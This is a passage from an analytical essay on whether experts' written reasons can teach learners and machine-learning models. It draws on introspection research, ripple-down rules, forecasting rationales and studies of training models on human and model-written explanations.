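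The beginner could see all the pieces and could presumably have named every one, but he lacked the grouping. Chase and Simon thought this perceptual process was too fast for players to describe accurately and probably not open to introspection. They also pointed out that a record of eye movements cannot show what information a player takes from the board. To connect this perception with good play, they cited earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players but think of better ones. Gary Klein later gave recognition a similar role in his account of how experienced people make decisions. The recall experiment measures memory for positions, so it supports the connection between perception and good play only indirectly, and it doesn't show how a beginner could learn the groups.

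### Naming a cue and detecting it

If expertise depends on perception, written reasons may leave out the most important part of it. The argument runs as follows.

1. In a rationale, an expert names a cue.
2. Naming a cue helps only a learner who can already detect it.
3. Expertise often consists in detecting the cue.
4. In those cases, therefore, the learner gets a word from the rationale and not the ability.

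Experts' rationales often help a trainee find the cues they name. For example, "Ill-defined 1 cm opacity at the right apex, no counterpart on the left" gives a place, a size and a comparison. If a trainee has the film in front of him, he can go to the top of the right lung, compare it with the left and look for something about a centimetre across, even if he has no idea what an opacity looks like. A rationale such as "suspicious appearance" doesn't help him in this way, because it adds little to the verdict.

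The second premise is true of a learner who cannot perceive the cue at all. Toribio (2024), a paper on why people miss the wrongness of some actions, opens by quoting the philosopher Quill Kukla, "Careful attention will not reveal colors to the color-blind." A model can also be unable to perceive a cue. If developers shrink a film 40 cm wide to 32 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.25 cm, so a 1 cm patch is smaller than a pixel and its shape is lost.

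But many learners could detect the cue if someone told them what to look for. Murdoch observes that an art critic can help us see more in a picture if we are in front of the same picture and know something of the critic's concepts. McDowell describes disputes in which someone runs out of arguments and can only say "You simply aren't seeing it". He thinks that even then a skilful description will sometimes help the other person see it.

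Words can also teach detection more slowly, by repetition. A single report containing the word "nodule" teaches little, but a learner with a thousand films can compare those whose reports use the word with those whose reports do not. The word then serves as a label for the cue, and the learner can work out what it refers to, much as the pigeons worked out what malignant tissue looks like. As with any label, the learner may instead associate the word with a shortcut, such as the white square. But the word still labels the cue better than the verdict does when the two differ, as when a radiologist reports an old, calcified nodule and asks for no scan. The second premise should therefore say that naming a cue helps only learners who can already detect it or have the cases they need to learn how.

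Expertise depends on detection more often in some fields than in others. Detection seems to matter a great deal in chess. The clinical psychologists in Goldberg's study were given eleven test scores, so any skill they had lay in weighing those scores. A lawyer who tells a student to check whether a contract limits the client's liability has passed on a useful ability in one sentence, because the student can find the clause by reading the contract.

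John's trouble on the subway is different again, because he can detect discomfort but doesn't notice it unprompted. If Joan nudged him and said "she's struggling", he would probably see it at once, and the woman might get a seat. But the remark might not help him notice the next passenger with heavy bags. A rationale can therefore fail to teach a learner to notice a cue, even when he understands the rationale fully and can find the cue when asked.

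A model with broad prior training may need less help than a trainee. It may already have learned from other images to detect such patches without connecting them with the verdict "scan". The expert's word then only has to make that connection, like telling a learner who can recognise cue 6 that it is the one that counts. The model's fluent use of the word "opacity" doesn't show whether it can detect the patch, but a developer can check by asking it which of a set of new films have one and comparing its answers with the radiologist's. If the model does well, a rationale may be as useful as many labels. If it does no better than chance, the developer should first teach it to detect the patch, perhaps with films on which the radiologist has outlined it.

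### How to test what someone noticed

Asking experts to describe a case can reveal how they saw it. Even M's change of view, which never shows in her conduct because she keeps her opinion to herself, could have been detected this way. If a friend she trusted had asked her to describe D before and after the change, the two descriptions would have differed.

The simplest test is to show the expert and the learner the same case, ask each what they notice, and compare their lists. The question must not hint at an answer, and the lists must be limited in length, because a learner that listed everything would match any expert. Suppose an X-ray has 50 features that someone might mention, the radiologist lists four, and the learner may list five. A learner choosing at random would match 0.4 of the radiologist's features on average, and three or more on only about one X-ray in 500. A learner could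 also score well by always listing the heart and the lungs, so its list for an X-ray should match the radiologist's list for that X-ray better than her lists for others.

A list of features does not show how someone grouped them. The chess experiment suggests testing this by showing people a case briefly, asking them to reconstruct it, and repeating the test with the parts scrambled. The scrambled version helps distinguish expertise in the field from a good memory.

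Pairs of cases that differ in one feature show what a verdict depends on. A researcher could make such a pair by digitally removing the patch from a film. If the learner's verdict changes, it depended on the patch. If it doesn't change, the learner may have missed the patch, noticed it but given something else more weight, or noticed it and given it no weight, as McDowell's courageous person does with danger. Asking the learner to describe both versions as well as judge them helps to distinguish these possibilities.

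A learner could pass all of these tests with a checklist. After reading a thousand rationales, it could look for the twenty features that experts mention most often and report whichever it finds. To detect this, a researcher can use cases with a feature that training never mentioned but an expert would notice at once, such as a chest X-ray with the heart on the right side, or a contract in which two clauses name different countries' laws. The researcher should test the learner on such cases both before and after training, because a model that already noticed the misplaced heart did not learn that from the expert.

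## Whether the reasons experts give are the reasons they judged by

An expert can explain what she based a judgement on only if she knows it herself, and sceptics doubt that experts usually do. They think people often have no access to what caused their judgements and, when asked, give a reason that sounds plausible and sincerely believe it. If so, a learner trained on experts' rationales would learn which reasons sound plausible for which verdicts.

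### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known evidence for this view. The researchers asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

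A learner would soon learn the preference for the right from only the shoppers' choices and the position of each pair. If it were trained instead on the reasons people usually give for liking stockings, such as the knit or the sheerness, it would search for differences that did not exist.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such tasks, having memorised a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, which was "Tide" for the detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever mentioned the memorised words when they explained their answers. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. Those reasons may have been partly right, since a student who had never heard of Tide could not have named it. Nisbett and Wilson concede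 more generally that the factor they varied may have been only one of several causes, and that people may have named a more important one.

To find out where such reasons come from, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Five factors varied between files, including whether the applicant had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how far each factor had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such factors would influence their own judgements.

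| Quality judged | Correlation of readers' reports with the factors' actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports closely matched the guesses of people who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same everyday beliefs about what influences such judgements. Those beliefs happen to be right about intelligence, because people know that academic results count. On this account, a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. However, each correlation covers only five factors, so one unusual factor could have shifted it substantially.

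Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, though their own predictions of those influences were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They asked their questions seconds or minutes after the judgement, so their results don't settle whether people report more accurately while still working on a task, as Ericsson and Simon later argued.

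A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stockings' position was a cause of the shoppers' decision process but not part of it, so we should not have expected introspection to reveal it. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help the learner, who needs to know what the choices depended on.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment shows that shoppers as a group were mistaken about their reasons, but it can't show that any one shopper was, because that shopper might have had some other reason for taking the pair on the right. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect the mistake in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter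 used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. In the other trials they generally explained the choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn, so some trace of the original reason had survived.

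Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call this effect choice blindness and present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Their evidence concerns snap judgements of strangers' faces with nothing at stake, and a radiologist has far better grounds for her verdicts. But the effect should worry a developer who shows experts their old labels and asks them to write the reasons. If a clerk had entered "no scan" for "scan", the expert might give reasons for "no scan" as if it had been her verdict. The developer could measure this risk by reversing a few labels and counting how often the expert objects.

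### Stated weights and revealed weights

When an expert judges from a list of known cues, researchers can check her account of how she judges more directly. They ask her how much weight she gives each cue, fit a formula to her verdicts, as Goldberg did with the clinical psychologists, and compare her stated weights with those in the formula. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, worked out how two stockbrokers used 11 facts about a company when they rated its shares for growth. Three years later, he and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research on judges' insight into their own weights and found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison.

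Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all these studies found at least some match between the weights experts reported and the weights they used. They attributed the match to training. A clinical psychologist learns from her teachers that a high score on a test's schizophrenia scale points to severe illness, so she could state that weight before seeing any patients. Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing this explanation by asking a stockbroker what weights the broker at the next desk uses. If that answer predicts the first broker's ratings as well as his description of his own weights does, his description shows only that he knows the rules of his trade.

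This explanation suggests that much of what experts write is also in the textbook. Their reasons still have some value, because a trainee needs the rules of the trade too, and a textbook can't show which rules the expert thought relevant to a particular patient.

The two sets of weights can differ even when the judge understands her own policy. Researchers infer both her stated policy and her actual one, and either inference can be wrong (Rakow 2014, *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*). Slovic's stockbrokers often let the importance of one fact depend on another. A broker who cared about rising earnings only when a company had little debt, for example, could not give a researcher one correct weight for earnings.

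In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. Each option was described by nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers fitted several methods of choosing to each person's decisions, including simple ones such as going by a single attribute. Only 40 per cent of people turned out to weigh every attribute and add them up, as earlier studies had assumed everyone did.

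The reported weights matched the fitted ones well. Each person's correlation between the two, across the nine attributes, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent named the right method, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

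Morris and colleagues also ran the test that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each person's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly lower than the choosers' own. So the choosers knew something about themselves that could not have been inferred from common beliefs or their visible choices. This surprised decision scientists. The 147 who read a description of the homes study predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

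These results refute the sceptical argument as a general claim about judgement. People can fail to notice an influence they would never count as a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and still give a good account of the considerations they weighed deliberately. But the studies tested lay people reporting their own tastes, and the researchers had told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. The participants also read all nine attributes in words on a screen, so the studies don't show that a radiologist could say how she found a patch on a scan.

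### Justifying a conclusion in its context

Some builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from experts, made a stronger claim than the psychologists. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, Compton and Jansen held that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion, but instead make up a justification for why it is correct, to fit the context in which they are asked.

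Compton and Jansen came to this view through Garvan ES1, a program that helped family doctors by adding clinical comments to the results of tests such as blood tests. The people who maintained its rules found the work frustrating. Experts at the institute that used the program would look at a case, make a recommendation and then, if asked, point to some features that supported it.

An expert's justification for a judgement can be right for that case but wrong as a general rule. If a radiologist says "scan him, there's a patch in the lung", she is contrasting this film with clear ones. If her remark were applied as a rule, every patient whose patch is an old scar would be sent for a scan. She knows that not all of them need one, but she didn't say so because nobody had asked about scars.

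In Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, experts give a reason only when the program gets a case wrong. Suppose a program for chest X-rays starts with the default answer "no scan".

1. The program answers "no scan" for the man with the cough. The radiologist corrects this to "scan" and picks out the feature "patch in the lung". The program adds rule 1, "if there is a patch in the lung, scan", and stores the man's film with it.
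2. The next film, a woman's, also shows a patch, so rule 1 gives "scan". The radiologist disagrees. The program lists the differences between the two cases: this patient is a woman, she has no cough, and her patch looks the same as it did ten years ago. The radiologist picks "unchanged for ten years".
3. The program attaches rule 2 to rule 1 as an exception: "if the patch is unchanged for ten years, no scan". It tests rule 2 only on films to which rule 1 applies.

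The man's film still gets "scan", because it doesn't meet the new condition. A film without a patch never reaches rule 2. If a patient with an unchanged patch later starts coughing up blood, the radiologist can add an exception to the exception, and the program will store that film as well. The program always gives the conclusion of the last rule that applied, and in the stricter versions of the method nobody deletes or rewrites an old rule.

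The radiologist only has to name a feature that the new case has and the stored case lacks, and that she thinks justifies the different verdict. She needs no insight into her own mind to do this, and the program can check that the cases differ in the way she says. If she carelessly picked "woman", the program would accept it and then wrongly answer "no scan" for the next woman with a fresh patch, so she would have to correct it again. Wrong verdicts therefore eventually reveal bad reasons. The method also spends her time on cases where the program's cue leads to the wrong verdict.

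But the program can list "unchanged for ten years" as a difference only if someone has decided to record it. Richards notes that a specialist usually helps choose the features at the start. Someone also has to look for those features in each case, as with the soybean program.

Richards also reports that ripple-down rules succeeded commercially, which suggests that experts found them convenient but isn't evidence that experts never explain how they judge. Participants in Morris and colleagues' study gave fairly accurate accounts of their own choices, although they described their policy across 100 choices, not their reason for any single choice.

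### A reason as a standard

A reason can be useful even if it played no part in the judgement. Suppose the radiologist recognises the nodule at a glance and only afterwards writes "no counterpart on the left". The difference between the two sides may have had nothing to do with her recognising it, but it is still a good reason to order a scan, and a trainee who learns to compare the sides may find nodules he would have missed. Her rationale can be read as a standard that the verdict should meet.

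Even the shoppers' reasons seem sounder on this view, because someone who judged the four pairs of stockings strictly by knit and sheerness would have correctly concluded that none was better than the others.

A learner who follows an expert's stated standard will disagree with her wherever something else influences her judgement. The learner is better off without influences such as tiredness or a film's position in the pile, but if the expert relies on a cue she can't name, the learner misses the most valuable part of her skill. Experts could also sincerely state a standard that does nothing for accuracy. Forecasting offers a way to check this, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened.

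*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a 2011–2015 tournament on world affairs. On 20 December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2 per cent chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The rationale was that time was running out and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons, which the United States wanted him to do.

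The language model GPT-4o scored every rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics on past events or relying on gut feeling, and a formula combined the scores into one. The researchers measured a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens has an error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the median of other recent forecasts was 0.6, with an error of 0.16, the forecaster's error was 0.12 lower than the crowd's.

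The combined score correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. The correlation for single forecasts is low partly because a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong by chance. Forecasts tended to be worse when their rationales oversimplified, expressed extreme confidence or appealed to gut feeling, and better when their rationales cited facts or considered timing. The score was more useful for spotting weak forecasts than for picking out the best.

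These correlations probably overstate how much the reasons alone reveal, because GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the rationale. Agreement between the two raised the combined score more than any other pattern. Human readers saw only the rationales. On the 5,190 rationales that both they and GPT-4o assessed, the readers' ratings correlated 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the combined score. The readers favoured long rationales. Their ratings correlated 0.62 with length, which was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy. In a later set of 42,809 forecasts, readers did slightly better than the combined score, at 0.19 against 0.16, but they still favoured length. A developer who asks people to pick the most helpful rationales for training is therefore likely to get the longest ones.

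Able forecasters may simply write better rationales, so none of this shows that adopting a better standard improves anyone's judgement. But the tournament's organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to a course in probability that taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who had no training.

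The course changed what people wrote. Trained forecasters' rationales averaged 42.5 words, compared with 29.0 for untrained forecasters. They also contained more statistical reasoning, more facts and more of the practices that forecasting experts recommend, even after allowing for length. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate. On a scale where 0 is the average for everyone who answered the same questions, the trained group scored −0.12 and the untrained group −0.13. In the first of the three seasons studied, the trained forecasters did better, by −0.07 to −0.46, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance, and it nearly disappeared in the next two seasons.

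The groups were so small that the data also fit a true benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the course may have helped a little. It clearly brought people's reasons closer to those of good forecasters, but their verdicts did not improve as much. A forecaster who has learned to consult similar past events must still decide which events are similar. For the talks with North Korea, he could count earlier rounds of the same talks or all negotiations that had stalled for years, and either count would make his rationale look more statistical.

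## Training models on written explanations

Since 2007, researchers have many times trained models on experts' written explanations and measured whether the models' verdicts improve. Some of these models beat models trained on labels alone, some match them, and some do far worse. How researchers use the explanations in training seems to account for more of this variation than the quality of the explanations.

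### Deleting the highlighted words

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) reported an early success with film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They used a public collection in which every review either recommended a film or advised against it. In 1,800 of the reviews, one author highlighted the phrases most likely to persuade a reader to see the film or avoid it, averaging eight or nine per review.

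Their classifier gave every word a weight and added up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero meant that the reviewer recommended the film. Suppose a review reads "The plot is thin, but the dancing is a joy to watch", and the annotator highlights "a joy to watch". Deleting those words leaves a second text, which Zaidan and colleagues call a contrast example. Nobody has labelled it, and it may still count as positive. But a classifier that relies on the right words should be less sure of that than it was for the full review. For each highlighted phrase in a positive review, the training therefore required that

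score(review) − score(review without the phrase) ≥ μ

where μ is the smallest acceptable gap. In a negative review, deleting a highlighted phrase had to raise the score by at least μ. The classifier could break the rule at a price, which was sensible because some highlights are poor.

The two texts differ only in the deleted words, so the rule makes those words count towards the verdict. A label alone requires only that the weights of all the words add up to a total on the right side of zero, and the program has to work out which words mattered. Zaidan and colleagues used this kind of pair to train a program, but it can also be used to test one, as when someone removes the patch from an X-ray to see whether the verdict changes.

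With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 other reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. When only half of the training reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7 per cent. An ordinary classifier trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases cut out, so the annotator had left much useful evidence unmarked. Annotators also sometimes highlighted the same words for opposite verdicts. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, and another used part of the same passage to support a mistaken negative verdict.

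### Other ways to use a reason

A language model has no single weight for each word, so developers usually use other methods to train it on reasons. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts these methods by whether they use the explanation as an input, as a target, or, like the contrast rule, to limit which models training can produce.

When the explanation is an input, the model reads it along with the case. For the man with the cough, the model would get the film and the radiologist's note, which ends "CT advised". Those two words reveal the verdict, and most readers could guess it from the rest of the note. A model that reads such notes during a test may score well only because a person has already judged the case, a fault that researchers call label leakage. A hospital also gains little from a program that needs a radiologist to explain each film first.

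As a target, the explanation is something the model learns to write. It can write the rationale first and then the verdict, in which case the verdict depends partly on what it has just written. It can also give the verdict first and explain it afterwards, and a user who wants only the verdict can then stop it early. A third option is to make two exercises out of each film, one asking for the verdict and one for the reason. The developer adds the penalties for the two exercises together:

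L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

L is the loss, the number that training reduces. L_label, the penalty for the verdict, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the expert's label. L_rationale is the average of the same penalty over the small pieces of text in the expert's rationale. If the rationale consists of highlights, L_rationale is instead the average penalty per word of the case for mispredicting whether the expert highlighted it. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the rationale. Setting λ to 0 trains the model on labels alone, and a very large λ trains it mostly to produce explanations.

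Averaging the verdict and the rationale separately matters because the verdict is much shorter. Suppose the verdict, "scan", is one piece of text and the rationale is 40 pieces. The model gives "scan" a probability of 0.3, for a penalty of 1.20, and each piece of the rationale a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. With λ = 1, the loss is 1.90, and it falls to 0.80 if the model learns to give "scan" a probability of 0.9. Training software commonly averages over all 41 pieces together. The loss then starts at 0.71, and the same improvement in the verdict lowers it only to 0.68. Raising the probability of each piece of the rationale from 0.50 to 0.514 would lower the loss by the same amount.

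### When an explanation has something to add

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which explanations should help. Each case was a row of 20 whole numbers, and the model had to say whether one number appeared more often than another. The first two numbers in the row determined which pair to compare. If the row began with 962 and 1, the model had to compare how often 80 and 40 appeared, and if it began with 962 and 2, how often 17 and 27 appeared. The explanation for any row beginning with 962 listed 962, 80, 40, 17 and 27. The training set had 500 different opening numbers but only ten rows for each.

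Models that saw only rows and labels stayed below 65 per cent accuracy. A model that looked up the explanations of earlier rows and read them with the new row scored above 95 per cent. It never saw the explanation of the row it was judging, so the result can't be due to an explanation leaking that row's label. The explanations stated information that a model could have learned from labels only with many more examples.

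The same method did not improve results on three existing collections of sentences with human-written explanations. Hase and Bansal suggest that a language model may already know what the explanation would tell it, or may be able to infer it from the case. For example, an explanation that a sleeping man is not running would add little for such a model.

Explanations should be most valuable where two cues nearly always occur together. Hase and Bansal also created this situation, by making the irrelevant pair of numbers agree with the relevant pair more often. Their models used the explanations to choose the right pair only in a narrow set of conditions. Ordinary training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will act on a sentence such as "I go by cue 6".

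In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) looked at why highlights made by people often fail to help models. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short passage and decides whether an answer to a question about it is right. BERT, an older language model, was right 68.1 per cent of the time after reading the whole passage and 73.9 per cent after reading only the sentences a person had highlighted, so the highlights were informative. But a model trained to find the highlights itself and answer from those words alone scored 67.0 per cent, slightly below the model trained without highlights.

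Part of the problem was that the usual loss function penalises missing a highlighted word and including an unnecessary one equally. When Carton and colleagues randomly removed highlighted words, the highlights lost their advantage over the full passage once about 40 per cent were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. Some highlights were also misleading: about a quarter led BERT to a wrong answer, and in roughly a quarter of those cases it had answered correctly from the whole passage. In a fact-checking task, for example, the annotator's highlights for the claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. left out the statement that it belongs to the Wanda Group. A person might not need that statement, but a model that sees only the highlights loses the best evidence against the claim.

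Carton and colleagues then penalised the model more heavily for missing highlighted words, had it select whole sentences, and marked the selected words as important instead of hiding the rest. The best combinations of these changes raised accuracy by 3 points on the reading task, 1 point on fact-checking and 0.4 points on a third task, where the gain could easily be due to chance. They also tried ignoring the highlights that misled the model, but this did not help, possibly because it left too few to learn from.

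### Recent results side by side

Much recent work uses rationales written by language models, which can now produce them in bulk. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave a commercial model the correct labels for Chinese-language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and had it write 252,507 rationales justifying them. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained rationales in the same way for health records, from which smaller models had to predict who would develop dementia within five years.

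Other studies started from what people had written or marked. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used passages that cancer specialists had highlighted in pathology reports as evidence of where in the body a cancer began. It added each passage to the training data as an extra example with the same label as its report. *MUSE* (Cohen and Hope, 2026) collected technical problems from scientific papers, along with the solutions the scientists chose and their reasons. Language models extracted and rewrote these reasons, so they keep the scientists' ideas but largely not their wording. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to imitate each of four people who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each verdict.

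| Study | Who wrote the reasons | How they entered training | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 7-billion-value model | A model that knew the label | Rationale first, then label | 88.5 average score | 80.0 |
| Same | Same | Label and rationale with separate losses | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Su and colleagues | A model that knew the outcome | Rationale first, in two styles | 0.504 precision–recall area | 0.313 and 0.306 |
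| Metzner and colleagues, two models | Cancer specialists | Highlights as extra examples | 88.5% and 90.0% accuracy | 88.8% and 90.4% |
| Cohen and Hope, Qwen3-32B | Scientists, reworded by models | Reason first, then solution | 3.1 out of 10 for novelty | 3.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Four annotators | Label and explanation together | None in the main comparison | 63.8% agreement with the annotator's label |

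The area under the precision–recall curve in the dementia study measures how well a model ranks people who later developed dementia above everyone else. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.22 because about 22 per cent of the people in the test developed dementia. Averaged over many training runs, the models trained to explain first had scores much closer to that of a random ranking than to those of the models trained on labels.

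### Explaining first

The low scores in the table come from models that had to write a rationale before giving a label. Shi and colleagues examined 400 cases that one of their models got right when it answered at once and wrong when it explained first. Most of the faulty explanations misread part of the text, and few had faulty logic. The model tended to work through the whole passage even when a few words would have settled the question, and every extra sentence was another chance to misread. Explaining first lowered scores less for larger models. The smallest model scored about 12 points below the same model trained on labels alone, and the largest about 4 points below.

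Su and colleagues tested the effect of order by training models on the same rationales with the label placed first. In one model, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.473 with labels alone, 0.390 with the rationale first and 0.567 with the label first. In the other, the three figures were 0.516, 0.404 and 0.505. The rationales were the same in both orders, so their content can't have caused the drop seen when they came first.

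Su and colleagues think this happened because the model that wrote the rationales knew who had developed dementia, so during training each rationale already pointed to the right label. In the test, the trained model had to write its own rationale without knowing the outcome and then base its prediction on it. The best model that explained first wrongly predicted dementia for 86 people, compared with 26 for the best model trained on labels, and it also missed more of the true cases. It often treated smoking, a high body-mass index or weak scores on cognitive tests as sufficient grounds for predicting dementia. These are reasonable things to mention when explaining why a particular patient became ill, but many people who stay well have them too. Compton and Jansen had seen experts' justifications fail in the same way when applied as general rules.

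Poor rationales are an unlikely explanation. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly for accuracy and consistency with the patient's record. Rationales of the same kind also helped when the researchers did no training and put five worked examples before the question. The chance that a model would rank a random future patient above a random other person rose from about 0.56 to 0.65. Training on labels alone still did better, at 0.73 on average.

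A radiologist reaches her verdict before she writes her report, so training a model to write the report first reverses her order. Training it to give the verdict first keeps her order, but the model then decides before it has written anything, so the report can affect the verdict only through changes to the model during training.

Explaining first helped one of the two models that Cohen and Hope trained to solve scientific problems, Qwen3-32B. Another language model, GPT-5, compared solutions to 156 new problems and preferred those from the version trained with reasons on 63 per cent of them, and those from the version trained on solutions alone on 21 per cent. Novelty and technical detail improved most, and feasibility improved less. A solution is a long text, and its author's reason for choosing it can guide what goes into it, whereas a dementia label has no details to fill in. But Qwen3-32B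 scored 4.2 for novelty before this training, higher than either trained version, so the reasons seem to have limited the damage done by training on solutions. They made no clear difference to the second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1.

### Giving the label its own weight

Shi and colleagues also show how much the label's share of the loss matters. They mixed exercises asking for a label with exercises asking for a rationale, so the model never had to explain before answering. When they averaged the loss over all the text, the long rationales outweighed the labels, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.0, below the 88.5 it reached with labels alone. When they averaged the loss separately for labels and rationales and added the two averages, it scored 88.8. Of their ways of using rationales in training, only this one consistently beat labels alone, and it worked best with equal weights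 (λ = 1 in the formula).

The advantage was largest for the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters and gained 3.6 points. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters gained 0.3 and 0.4 points. The pattern was similar on kinds of task that the researchers had left out of training. In reading comprehension, rationales raised the smallest model's score from 28.2 to 39.4, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 80.8 to 81.4. This fits Hase and Bansal's suggestion that explanations add little to what a capable model can already work out, at least on ordinary tasks like these. An expert's reasons in a specialised field might give such a model more new information.

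### Whose reasons the model learns

Rationales can improve a model's accuracy even when they don't come from a person. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that program-generated highlights helped classify reviews as much as human ones did. In Shi and colleagues' study, the commercial model's rationales improved smaller models without any expert's account of the cases. These results are useful to a developer who wants accuracy, but they are weak evidence that an expert's own reasons pass on her judgement, because a model that justifies a known label draws on its own knowledge and may never mention what she noticed.

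Explanations written by people also reflect their writers' habits. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of their four annotators had written an explanation. It was right 57.3 per cent of the time when given one explanation with its label, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and 96.4 per cent of the time when given 50 from the same person. One annotator wrote at greater length than the others, and another used more words such as "might" and wrote more often in the first person. The annotators also read the task differently. For example, some objected more readily than others that the first sentence left something unsaid.

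A developer can try to account for such habits. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, described mathematically how a given annotator chooses what to highlight, so that a program could infer more from her choices. Chen and colleagues instead trained their models to reproduce the habits. After ordinary training on one person's labels and explanations, they showed the models pairs of explanations for the same case and label, one by that person and one by somebody else, and rewarded them for preferring that person's. The models' explanations became easier to recognise as hers, but their agreement with her labels did not improve, going from 63.8 to 62.7 per cent in one model and staying at 51.2 per cent in the other.

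### Spending the same hours differently

Most of these comparisons hold the number of cases fixed and so ignore the extra time an expert spends on a rationale. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators. Three took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to classify and highlight a review as to only classify it, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The smaller increases make sense because classifying a review already requires reading it and finding some evidence.

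If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 plain ones. The highlighted reviews gave 89.3 per cent accuracy and the plain ones 88.5, a difference of fewer than two reviews in the test of 200, so it is safest to treat the two as equal. Highlighting only half of the 800 would take as long as 1,200 plain reviews and gave 89.2 per cent, which is nearly the same accuracy for less time. Highlights were also most useful once extra labels had begun to add less accuracy. Going from 800 to 1,600 plain reviews added 1.6 points, and highlighting those 1,600 added another 3.7. For an annotator as slow as the fourth, 1,600 plain reviews take as long as about 355 highlighted ones, and the plain reviews would probably give higher accuracy.

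Metzner and colleagues compared 96,679 highlighted passages with 96,679 newly labelled reports, matching the number of annotations rather than the hours spent on them. The extra reports raised accuracy to 90.3 and 90.8 per cent in the two models, against 88.8 and 90.4 with the highlights, and the researchers advise spending annotators' effort on more reports. But each new report gives a specialist nearly 600 more words to read, whereas she has already read the report when she highlights a passage in it.

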